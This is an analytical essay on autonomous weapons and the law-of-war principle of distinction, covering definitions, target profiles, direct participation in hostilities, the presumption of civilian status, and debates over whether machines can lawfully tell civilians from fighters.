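# Autonomous Weapons and the Distinction Between Civilians and Combatants

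## Autonomous weapons and the law they operate under

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Navies have relied on such weapons since the early 1980s, chiefly to shoot down missiles, and armies have laid mines, which work on much the same principle, for far longer. The people who use them must obey international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its first rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Lawyers, engineers, philosophers and governments have disagreed for about twenty years about whether anyone can follow that rule when using an autonomous weapon.

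### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on what happens after activation, and a weapon can meet it without any artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that works to uphold the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, movement, weight or radio emissions, and the weapon strikes when the measurements fit a stored pattern. The user therefore does not choose the particular person or object to be hit, and probably does not know which it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. The US Department of Defense defines these weapons in nearly the same terms, and adds that a weapon remains autonomous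 even if an operator is watching and can override it.

A target profile is the stored pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, treats such profiles as a technical necessity because a system that finds and strikes targets by itself must have some condition for striking. A pressure mine has about the simplest profile possible, a weight above a certain figure, which both a soldier and a farmer fit.

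Loitering munitions, small aircraft that carry a warhead and circle over an area until they detect a target, have more elaborate profiles than mines. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes one of them, the Israeli Harpy. It detects radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks any that match. A munition with a camera instead of a radio receiver relies on image recognition. Engineers train its software on many labelled pictures of targets such as tanks. In flight the software scores each shape in view for its similarity to those pictures, and a score above a set threshold triggers the attack. A mine's trigger weight is easy to read off, but an image profile is spread over a great many learned numbers, and even its makers may struggle to say which feature of a picture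 produced a high score. All these profiles describe how a target registers on a sensor, and a person still has to judge whether the law permits attacking it.

Several kinds of weapon resemble autonomous weapons but fall outside the ICRC's definition. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches the video, picks the target and fires, no matter how much of the flying the computer does. Commentators sometimes confuse autonomous flight with autonomous targeting. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, cites the American LUCAS attack drone, which US forces used against Iran in February 2026, as proof that autonomous weapons are a present problem. But the drone it describes navigates by itself towards a target and explodes on impact, and autonomous navigation alone does not meet the ICRC's definition.

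A missile locked on a target that a person chose also falls outside the category of autonomous weapons. Its seeker may correct the aim in the last seconds, but somebody has already picked out the radar or ship to attack. As Sari points out, if the crew widen the release settings so that the seeker may choose any member of a class of targets within a search area, the missile begins to select targets, and the same hardware becomes an autonomous weapon.

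Decision-support systems are software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets to analysts. A person makes at least one decision before any attack, though Sari concedes that in some uses the person's role may shrink to confirming what the software proposed. The law of weapons treats decision-support systems differently from autonomous weapons, but how much they differ in practice depends on how much the person contributes to the decision.

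### The argument and its terms

The public argument over autonomous weapons began in the 2000s. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that machines free of fear and anger might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, warned that robots could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in 2007 who could justly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a machine. Human Rights Watch and other groups began to campaign for a ban in 2012. The following year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states decide by consensus, agreed to hold expert meetings. The first took place in Geneva in May 2014.

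Much of the debate since then has been about definitions. The philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood divide the competing definitions into a "standard" and a "demanding" view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The standard view is the one given above. Under the demanding view, an autonomous weapon must have something closer to a mind. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to announce that Britain had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since softened the wording. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon able to rewrite its own workings in the field could never pass the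 testing that the law requires, so this kind of definition would make autonomous weapons illegal before anyone had argued the question.

That objection seems right, but the standard view also has problems. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and, on a loose reading of "engage", even a propaganda chatbot that picks out people online and messages them. Lundgren and Wood would keep it as a base and add detail for each purpose. The breadth matters little for the problem of distinction, since with both a mine and an image-recognising drone, nobody looks at the particular target before the weapon strikes it.

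In early September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a working characterisation, with 128 countries taking part according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lundgren and Wood report that the text covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening. In 2019 the group had joined the three verbs with "or", which covers any weapon that performs even one of these functions. Later drafts used "and/or", then dropped "identify", then restored it. Sari counts at least five senses in which delegates used "identify", from noticing an object against the background to classifying it in law as a military objective. Most now use it to mean matching an object to a target profile, which a weapon can do without determining whether the object is legally a military objective.

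Just before adoption, the group's Dutch chair stated two interpretations of the definition, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. First, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Second, choosing the category of target in advance does not exclude a weapon from the definition. A weapon is excluded only if people selected the specific target or group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

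The ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. Many delegations in Geneva exclude them, arguing that a mine merely reacts to whatever disturbs it and that a CCW protocol already covers mines. The first reason is weak, because a mine that needs the weight of a truck to set it off does sort its targets, if very crudely. The second is better, but mines are still the closest thing to a long trial of weapons that strike on a sensor reading. States restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most concluded that restrictions were not protecting civilians and banned anti-personnel mines outright.

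### From ship defence to wider use

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. It entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. During an engagement, it searches for and detects targets, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires and checks whether it has hit, without operator input. It works this way because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond. It has caused comparatively little legal trouble because an object flying at a warship at a missile's speed over open sea is seldom anything but a missile.

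Most autonomous weapons in service resemble the Phalanx in this respect. According to the ICRC, militaries typically aim them at missiles, radars and warships, in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in position, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. This is reasonable evidence that forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully under tight limits, but it is almost no evidence that the weapons can distinguish fighters from civilians, because systems like the Phalanx have not been used for that task.

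The limits on how autonomous weapons are used are loosening. The ICRC's 2025 paper describes the use of AI in targeting, swarms, and a wider range of targets and situations of use, with loitering munitions as the main example of an offensive autonomous weapon. Evidence of attacks on people is less complete. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions with a "fire, forget and find" capability had pursued retreating forces in Libya in March 2020, but Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish how much of the target selection the munitions did themselves. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told *New Scientist* that about two years earlier a group of ten AI-controlled drones, with no human oversight, had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers, but no one has confirmed this. The ICRC still says that autonomous weapons are currently used against objects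 rather than people, which is probably true of the great majority of uses but may already be out of date in a few cases.

### The rules for attacks

Three rules govern every attack, and the fullest treaty statement of them is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. An "attack" includes defensive as well as offensive violence, so the rules also apply to weapons that guard a ship or a fence.

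Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. The tests for who counts as a civilian are complex and need separate treatment. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank is military by nature and normally remains so. A civilian lorry borrowed by an army to carry troops is a military objective only during that use, and a target profile that fits it will also fit the same model full of fleeing civilians.

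Even when a target is lawful, proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Those who launch the attack must make this comparison beforehand, based on what they can reasonably foresee. Both the expected harm and the advantage can change with circumstances. A munition like the Harpy would detect the same signal from a radar on a hillside as from the same radar beside a block of flats, but the expected civilian harm from a strike would be far greater beside the flats.

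The rule on precautions requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, give effective advance warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. On the ICRC's reading, a weapon's speed does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that leaves a person time to intervene, the rule may require it.

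All three rules require judgements about a particular target at a particular time, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. Sari thinks advance assessment is not enough, because the duty to verify applies to the actual thing struck and so cannot be fully met when the weapon is activated. Both positions favour small areas and short missions.

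Breaking these rules is different from using a forbidden weapon. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC interprets this strictly, asking that lawful use be possible in all the weapon's normal or expected circumstances. It thinks weapons whose machine learning keeps changing their behaviour after activation would probably fail this test. A lawful weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack. For example, a munition that searches for a certain type of troop carrier might be lawful to use over an empty desert, but releasing it in a district where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to set it off would be an indiscriminate attack. Much of the argument about a ban is over whether autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves or only when used in certain ways.

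The law also varies with the kind of conflict. In a war among states, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 apply in full, together with Additional Protocol I for states that have joined it. Far less treaty law covers fighting between a state and an organised armed group, or between such groups. One article common to the four Conventions applies, along with a shorter second protocol in some of these conflicts. These conflicts also have no combatants in the strict sense, meaning soldiers whom the enemy may not prosecute merely for fighting. In a 2005 study for the ICRC, Jean-Marie Henckaerts and Louise Doswald-Beck found that the three rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind the parties to both kinds of conflict as customary law, which does not depend on signing a treaty. Not all states accept every formulation of these customary rules; Turkey, which has not joined Additional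 Protocol I, entered a reservation to that effect in Geneva in September 2026. Riots and isolated shootings are not armed conflicts, so they fall under law-enforcement rules, the human-rights standards that allow killing only as a last resort to protect life.

The kind of conflict also affects how well autonomous weapons can identify targets. The target profiles that work best describe the equipment of state armed forces, such as tanks, air-defence radars and warships. An armed group that travels in pickup trucks has very little equipment that fits these profiles.

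## Who may be attacked in war

The enemies of an armed group mostly attack its people rather than its equipment, so they have to know which people they may lawfully attack. International humanitarian law recognises two grounds for attacking a person, status and conduct. Members of a side's armed forces are lawful targets because of their status, at almost any time and whatever they are doing. Civilians lose their protection from attack through their conduct if they take a direct part in hostilities, but only while they are participating.

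The treaties do not define a "direct part" or set out who belongs to an armed group that is fighting a state. The ICRC tried to fill these gaps with *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which its legal adviser Nils Melzer wrote after five meetings with military, government and academic lawyers. The lawyers never reached agreement, and the text gives only the ICRC's views. It is not legally binding, since only treaties and custom make law. Most later arguments about who is a lawful target still start from it, including those made by people who reject it.

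### Status

Regular soldiers are easy to classify because a state's own law determines who has enlisted and their uniforms show it. An enemy may attack them whatever their job, so a cook or a clerk is as lawful a target as a rifleman, even while asleep or retreating. Soldiers become civilians again when they are discharged or, if they are reservists, when they return to civilian life. The main exception is medical and religious personnel, whom an enemy may not attack unless they commit hostile acts outside their proper role.

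Militias and resistance movements that fight for a state also count as armed forces if they are organised and answer to its command. The Geneva Conventions set four conditions for these forces: a responsible commander, a distinctive sign, weapons carried openly, and respect for the laws of war. Melzer reads these as conditions for prisoner-of-war status after capture. If they also decided who counts as armed forces, fighters could gain the stronger protection of civilians by taking off their uniforms. The only unorganised fighters whom the law does not class as civilians are those in a *levée en masse*, in which the inhabitants of unoccupied territory spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader.

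Non-state armed groups seldom enlist members formally. People join through family, clan or coercion, and often wear civilian clothes. Melzer therefore defines membership by what a person does for the group. A member is someone with a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves preparing, commanding or carrying out hostile acts. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight is a member even before taking part in any fighting. Recruiters, financiers, propagandists and arms smugglers remain civilians, even if the group depends on them.

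Military lawyers have criticised this definition for treating the two sides unequally. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian forces' legal branch, objected in 2010 that an army's cook is a lawful target while the insurgents' cook is not. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* is broader. It allows commanders to infer membership from a rank or an identity document, and also from behaviour such as following the group's directions or travelling along its clandestine routes. Watkin is right that the treatment is unequal, but an attacker is unlikely to mistake a uniformed army cook for a villager. The insurgents' cook looks like a villager, and so does a shepherd whose usual mountain path is also one of the group's routes. The American test puts more bystanders at risk than the ICRC's narrower one, which rules out some targets.

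### Conduct

A civilian's act amounts to direct participation under the guidance only if it passes three tests together.

1. **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm the military operations or military capacity of a side, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
2. **Direct causation.** The act must be likely to bring about that harm in one causal step, or must be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does so.
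3. **Belligerent nexus.** The purpose of the act must be to support one side in the conflict by harming another.

The first test is whether harm is likely, so a bomb that fails to explode still counts. Military harm need not involve violence. Tapping the enemy command's telephones or clearing the enemy's mines is enough, but refusing to help an army is not. Cutting off a town's water may be a crime, but it does not meet the test unless it has a military effect or is likely to cause death, injury or destruction.

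Most disputes concern causation. Planting a roadside bomb passes the test, but buying the parts or assembling them in a workshop does not, even though the explosion could not happen without these steps. The second half of the test exists because people divide the work in modern attacks. One person may fly a drone, another mark the target and a third relay the orders, and all of them take a direct part. Distance in space or time makes no difference, so someone who lays a mine directly causes its explosion even if it comes months later.

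This test is hard to apply to autonomous software. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026) consider a civilian hacker who gives a system of AI agents a broad goal and leaves it to plan and carry out the attacks. The hacker decides much less in advance than a person who lays a mine and determines what will set it off. The software makes the later decisions, and no other human takes part whose conduct the law could classify. They conclude that the guidance would treat the launch as indirect participation, like weapons production, and leave the hacker immune from attack. A court might well avoid that result, since Melzer counts loading bombs for a planned raid as direct participation even if the target will be selected only during the operation, and launching the software looks similar. But his example assumes that people select the target, which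 leaves a gap when software does so.

Nexus concerns the purpose of an act, which Melzer distinguishes from the person's state of mind. Civilians who block a road so that insurgents can withdraw are taking part in hostilities, but refugees who block it while fleeing are not, even if they badly delay an army. Because motive does not matter, even children and people acting under threat can lose their protection from attack. A driver who does not know there is a bomb in the van keeps that protection.

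The United States has not accepted the three tests as a statement of the law. In *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), Major Ryan Krebsbach contrasts them with the American manual, which gives commanders a list of considerations to weigh together, including how closely an act is connected with military operations and how important it is to those operations. This approach suits cases that the ICRC did not foresee. However, two honest commanders can reach opposite conclusions about the same person, and there is no fixed rule to program into a weapon in advance.

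### How long the loss of protection lasts

Under both Additional Protocols, civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities. Melzer counts preparing for a specific attack, and travelling to and from it, as direct participation. Participation ends when the person puts down or hides the weapon and turns to something else. Protection then returns, even for someone who has taken part many times. Lawyers call this cycle of losing and regaining protection the revolving door. Melzer defends it as a deliberate part of the law, because past participation is a poor guide to what a civilian will do next, and a soldier cannot tell whether a man hoeing a field means to fight again.

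Critics reply that the ICRC's time limits let someone who farms by day and fights by night sleep safely between attacks, while his enemies may be killed in their beds. Israel's High Court of Justice rejected that outcome in 2006. It held that a civilian who makes a terrorist organisation his "home" and commits a chain of hostile acts may be attacked even during the short rests between them, because each rest is preparation for the next act. Under the American manual, people who repeatedly take part in hostilities also do not regain protection between acts. Bill Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, likewise criticised the ICRC's limits as too generous to persistent fighters.

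Melzer answers that the revolving door was never meant to apply to members of organised groups. The enemy may attack anyone with a continuous combat function until that person leaves the group, for instance by moving away for good and returning to civilian life. The disagreement is therefore about people who fight repeatedly without belonging to a group, such as a villager who plants a bomb every week on his own. Under the guidance, soldiers may attack him only during each bombing, from preparation to return, while the American view also allows them to attack him between bombings.

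Even this difference is smaller than it looks, because the guidance lets an attacker infer a combat function from repeated participation. Both sides would rely on a record of earlier acts, but they disagree about whether the record must also link the person to a group. Requiring that link seems better, because it gives the attacker something to check besides a prediction about one person. But such records take time to compile, so troops who come under fire seldom have them and can judge only by what the people in front of them are doing.

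### The presumption of civilian status

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, which applies to wars between states, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about the person's status. The ICRC extends this presumption to doubt about a person's conduct, and to conflicts with armed groups. No major authority argues that the slightest doubt rules out an attack. Melzer says attackers should be as certain as they reasonably can be, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to their own troops or to civilians.

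Several states have narrowed the rule. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. France made a similar declaration in 2001. The United States, which has never ratified the Protocol, denied in its 2016 manual that customary law contained any such presumption, arguing that fighters would exploit one by hiding among civilians.

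The Pentagon reversed this wording in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the information available, assessed in good faith, indicates otherwise. Being a man of military age is not enough by itself to overcome that presumption. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on West Point's law-of-war blog Articles of War, the Army lawyer Michael Meier welcomed the change as a correction that matched what American forces already did. Another post on the blog called it the reversal of a longstanding position. The change plainly did reverse the Pentagon's stated view of the law, whatever American forces had been doing in practice.

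Under Article 50 of the Protocol, any doubt left after the inquiry is still resolved in the person's favour. The American presumption applies at the start of the inquiry, and contrary information can displace it even if some serious doubt remains. It also does little for people in categories that a government already counts as targets, so its practical value depends on how broad those categories are. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reported for ProPublica that the Trump administration had ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025 and, according to current and former officials, had broadened its target categories.

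### Fighters who are out of the fight

Soldiers and members of armed groups regain protection when they are hors de combat. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, people are hors de combat if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that they cannot defend themselves. In all three cases, they must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions also protects people hors de combat in conflicts with armed groups.

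Combatants who want to surrender must make their intention clear. They can lay down their weapons and raise their hands, show a white flag, or shout an offer to surrender, provided that they stop fighting. Wounds are harder to judge. A soldier who has lost a leg but is still firing remains a lawful target. A soldier who has fainted may not be attacked, even if uninjured.

Article 41 protects anyone who "should be recognized" as hors de combat in the circumstances, so an attacker's honest failure to notice is not always an excuse. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends autonomous weapons, links this to the principle, from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they acted. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at a man before they shoot, but a helicopter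 crew overhead often cannot, so the article holds the crew to a lower standard. The lower standard is fair up to a point, but attackers must also do what is feasible to find out whether a person is hors de combat. A crew with a good camera and time to use it is therefore not excused for missing what another look would have shown.

Another dispute is whether soldiers may kill a lawful target whom they could easily capture. Melzer maintains that it would defy basic humanity to kill an enemy when there is clearly no need. The experts he consulted disagreed about this passage, and one group insisted that the laws of war contain no duty to capture. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon lawyer who took part in the meetings, dismissed it in the title of his reply as "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". Israel's High Court took a position close to the ICRC's, ruling that forces may not attack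 a civilian taking part in hostilities if they can use a less harmful means, such as arrest, unless that would put soldiers' lives at too great a risk.

### Hard cases

A shopkeeper in a failed state keeps a rifle behind the counter because no police will come. If the gangs in his street belong to no side in an armed conflict, law-enforcement rules govern any dispute he has with them. If there is a war and soldiers come to loot the shop, shooting at them does not make him a participant in hostilities, because he is defending himself against an unlawful attack. Melzer notes that otherwise looters could make their victim a lawful target by attacking him. If he fires on a passing patrol to help the local militia, he takes a direct part in hostilities, and if he does so as a standing member of the militia, he is a lawful target because of that membership. Whether his shooting counts as participation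 therefore depends on its purpose. An observer cannot judge that purpose from the sight of the rifle, but only after he has fired, and only by knowing what provoked him.

One of several lookouts in an ambush certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Melzer thinks the same is probably true of an unarmed person in a restaurant who telephones target locations to an attacking air force. Someone who passes on general political news is not participating. The distinction depends on the content of the call and whether a particular operation relies on it. Watching a man at a window with a phone to his ear will not reveal either, though intercepting the call might.

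A man cuts through the fence of an army base and steals a crate of rifles. If he wants to keep or sell them, he has harmed the army without supporting its enemy, and the guidance treats him as a criminal. If an armed group sent him, he meets all three tests. The same is true of a burglar whom rebels hire to steal the rifles, because he serves their operation even if he cares only about the fee. A thief who steals for profit and finds a rebel buyer a week later probably never becomes a lawful target, since the theft was private and selling weapons is ordinarily indirect participation. Whether the thief may be attacked therefore depends on whom he stole for, which a sentry cannot tell by watching him.

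Melzer's experts generally agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection from attack, because they build up an army's capacity to do harm without doing the harm themselves. The factory is a military objective, but an attacker must count the workers inside as civilians when judging proportionality. The experts disagreed about people who make roadside bombs for armed groups, and some also had doubts about exceptionally important scientists, such as those who worked on nuclear weapons in the Second World War. A bomb-maker's status depends on whether the work is general supply or preparation for a particular attack. An outsider can usually classify the staff of a state arms plant from the nature of the place, but would need to know the armed group's plans to classify someone making bombs at home. Drivers of ammunition trucks are easier to classify, because their route often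 shows whether they are participating directly in hostilities. Delivering ammunition to guns in action at the front is direct participation, but driving it from the factory to a port is not.

According to Melzer, whether a voluntary human shield may be attacked depends on whether the person is a physical obstacle. His experts discussed a woman who hid two gunmen behind her robe while they fired, which directly helped them fight. People who stand on the roof of a command post to deter an air strike do not stop a bomb. They make the attack harder to justify under proportionality, and Melzer points out that they could not do so unless the law still protected them. The experts could not agree on where to draw the line. Israel's High Court used a different test in 2006, holding that people who shield fighters voluntarily, out of support for them, take a direct part in hostilities, while those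 whom the fighters force to do it do not. This is much harder for a soldier or a camera to judge than whether a body blocks a line of fire, because volunteers on a roof look the same from the air as hostages. If the attacker cannot tell them apart, the presumption of protection covers them all.

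## The argument from opponents who have no soldiers

In the hard cases of the thief, the shopkeeper and the man on the telephone, an onlooker could not see the decisive fact. Critics of autonomous weapons base their best-known legal argument on this difficulty. The argument concerns opponents with no recognisable armed forces.

1. An attacker may lawfully attack a person only because of that person's status or conduct.
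2. An opponent without soldiers shows no status.
3. The attacker must therefore judge people's conduct, which means working out what they intend and what their acts will cause.
4. A machine that strikes on a target profile cannot make that judgement reliably enough.
5. Using such a machine against people in these places therefore breaches the rule of distinction.

Noel Sharkey had made a large part of this argument by 2008, though he applied it to armed robots everywhere. *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller's article comparing machines with human soldiers, sets out his reasons. A robot's sensors may show that something is a human being, but not much else. Nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Better sensors would not solve the problem, because a robot would still lack the common sense to understand what is going on around it.

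In 2012, the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello applied the argument to robots that an army moves from a battlefield without civilians into a setting full of them. Where there are no civilians, a robot can treat everyone it meets as a combatant, but in a town it has to work out who is fighting. They thought this often requires attributing intentions to people, and they doubted that a machine without emotions could predict what people with emotions would do. They did not claim that the problem was insoluble, but they wrote that until there was much more progress, "we should not be sanguine" about the advantages of robots among civilians.

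The legal scholar Elliot Winter returned to the question in a 2020 article on autonomous weapons and the principle of distinction. Nathan Wood, the philosopher who wrote *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, lists Winter among the critics but also cites his point that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. Winter's article can support both the criticism and this point, because recognising uniforms does not help against opponents who do not wear them.

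### Who the opponents are

The phrase "no soldiers" can mean three things: fighters who wear civilian clothes, a population that does not fight, or a side that fields only machines. The argument applies best to fighters in civilian clothes. They may be lawful targets, but they look like their neighbours, who may carry the same rifles in a failed state or a civil war.

If nobody in a population is fighting, everyone in it is protected from attack, so a weapon set to strike people can only strike the wrong ones, however good its sensors are. But attackers seldom know that nobody is fighting. Trabucco and Heller imagine a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. To spare them, a soldier or a machine must recognise that they are not wearing a uniform or the badge of an armed group, that they are cutting grass and not digging a trench,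 and that the sickles are not rifles. The earlier attacks make a soldier far more likely to mistake the sickles for rifles, even though those attacks are not evidence about these women.

### When one side sends only machines

A state that fights only with machines leaves its enemy no combatants to attack on the battlefield. This makes distinction easier for the enemy's own autonomous weapons, because civilians do not use robot tanks. The concerns are what entitles a state to kill people who cannot hurt anyone on its side, and whom those people will attack instead.

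Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, raised this argument in "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare" (2002), three years after NATO's air war over Kosovo. Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, and many are conscripts. In Kahn's view, they may kill one another only because each threatens the other, so that both act in self-defence. A state has a duty to protect its own soldiers, but if it succeeds completely, the enemy no longer threatens them and they lose their right to kill. Kahn thought a campaign without risk to one side was closer to policing, in which officers may use force only against people who have individually done something to warrant it. He also worried that a weaker side, unable to reach the stronger side's soldiers, would attack its civilians instead.

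In *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, Kaempf applies the same reasoning to American wars since 1991. Enemy fire killed no Americans in the Kosovo campaign. In Afghanistan, 40 American soldiers had died by the end of March 2002, only eight of them in combat, and the Taliban government had already fallen. By August 2012, however, American deaths had reached 1,961 in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq. Kaempf considers these numbers low for such long wars, but they suggest that the United States could overthrow a government at very little risk to its soldiers and could not control a country that way, because its troops had to patrol among the inhabitants. Ground robots that took over the patrols would come closer to Kahn's riskless war than bombing did.

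The American philosopher Bradley Strawser answered this kind of objection in 2010 in defence of remotely piloted drones. He argued that commanders must not expose soldiers to deadly risk unless the risk helps achieve something worthwhile, just as a bomb squad that owns a robot should not send a technician. The enemy has no right to a fair fight when the war is just and the attack is justified, and putting the pilot in danger does not improve an unjustified attack.

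Kahn holds that soldiers may kill in war because each side endangers the other, whatever its cause, while Strawser holds that what permits killing is the wrong the enemy is doing. Strawser's view more easily explains why a gunner may shell a barracks whose occupants' rifles cannot reach him. Kahn's defenders can reply, as Kaempf does, that the danger need only be mutual across the war as a whole. Kaempf also calls mutual risk the legal basis for killing, but he is mistaken, because no treaty makes an attack's lawfulness depend on danger to the attacker.

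Kahn's worry about civilians could be justified even if he is wrong about what permits killing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes how NATO protected its crews over Kosovo by bombing from high altitude, beyond the reach of Serbian anti-aircraft fire, and so identified and hit its targets less accurately than it could have. Unmanned aircraft can avoid this trade-off because they can fly low without endangering a pilot. Retaliation is harder to prevent, because if a state loses only equipment, its enemy has a reason to look for losses that would hurt more. Gartzke asks in *Blood and robots* whether war becomes "costless" once machines replace people at the front, or whether its logic still requires human sacrifice.

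An enemy facing no soldiers on the battlefield must still distinguish civilians from combatants, and it still has some lawful targets. It may attack the machines, the factory that builds them, the command posts, and any operators who belong to the armed forces, even at a base on another continent. Many of these targets are in or near towns, so civilians would be at greater risk even if the enemy obeyed the law.

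If Kahn is right, the state with the machines also has a moral duty that goes beyond the law. An enemy's uniform would no longer be enough to justify killing, and the state would have to judge individual conduct even on a conventional battlefield. Critics of autonomous weapons usually claim only that such judgement is necessary when the enemy has no uniforms.

### Status and conduct without uniforms

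Under settled law, an attack on a person must be justified by that person's status or conduct, but lawyers can disagree about when a strike counts as an attack on a person. Wood imagines an army sending a small armed drone into an enemy command centre in a city, where between five and ten civilians work, including cleaners and secretaries. The drone recognises combat dress well but weapons less well, and sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The army expects it to kill three to five civilians, while a bomb would kill everyone in the building. Wood argues that the army is attacking the command centre whichever weapon it uses, so the civilian deaths are incidental and the law may even require it to choose the drone.

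The ICRC instead treats each strike by an autonomous weapon on a person or object it has selected as a separate attack, which begins when someone activates the weapon. On that view, shooting a cleaner for holding a mop would look like an attack on a civilian. Wood has a strong point about the numbers, since it would be odd if a rule meant to protect the cleaners led an attacker to bomb them instead. But his example depends on a building that is itself a military objective, and a village where a few residents may be insurgents is not one. Additional Protocol I forbids bombarding separate targets scattered through a village as if they were a single objective. An attacker in the village therefore needs grounds for attacking each person, as the critics' first premise requires.

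The claim that an opponent without soldiers shows no status is still too broad. Some armed groups wear uniforms, and members of other groups may have a lasting combat role that intelligence officers can discover from informants and intercepted calls. An army could load the faces of known members into a munition. But people would then have chosen the specific targets, so the munition would probably fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Dutch chair read it in Geneva. The claim does hold for weapons that select targets by a general profile.

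Wood points out that the law puts part of the burden on the fighters. Additional Protocol I requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians, or at least to carry their weapons openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see them preparing for it. An openly carried rifle would be a fair sign of a fighter if everyone obeyed this rule, but insurgents often ignore it, and Wood notes that civilians in failed states may need to carry arms. Civilians keep their protection even when a fighter breaches his duty by hiding among them.

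The premise about intention is too strong if it means that attackers must know what people are thinking. Wood points out that people who surrender must show it clearly, so their enemies need not guess at secret intentions. Melzer treats direct participation in much the same way, separating the purpose of an act from the person's state of mind. Guarini and Bello's point about emotion therefore carries less weight in law than it might seem to, because a machine does not have to feel anything to detect that a man is firing at a patrol.

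Purpose and causation still matter, though, and often cannot be seen, as with the thief and the man on the telephone. The premise therefore holds for many forms of participation, but hardly at all for open attacks on soldiers.

### Waiting for a hostile act

Wood's main reply to the critics relies on that exception. Among people without uniforms, he argues, distinction often requires soldiers to hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act, and engineers can build the same restraint into an autonomous weapon. The system would treat everyone as a civilian by default and strike only if its software detected that a person had a weapon and was using it in a way that permits an attack, such as pointing it at friendly troops. Both are largely tasks of object recognition. Wood adds that human soldiers cannot tell a resting insurgent from a farmer either, so critics should not treat this difficulty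 as a fault unique to machines.

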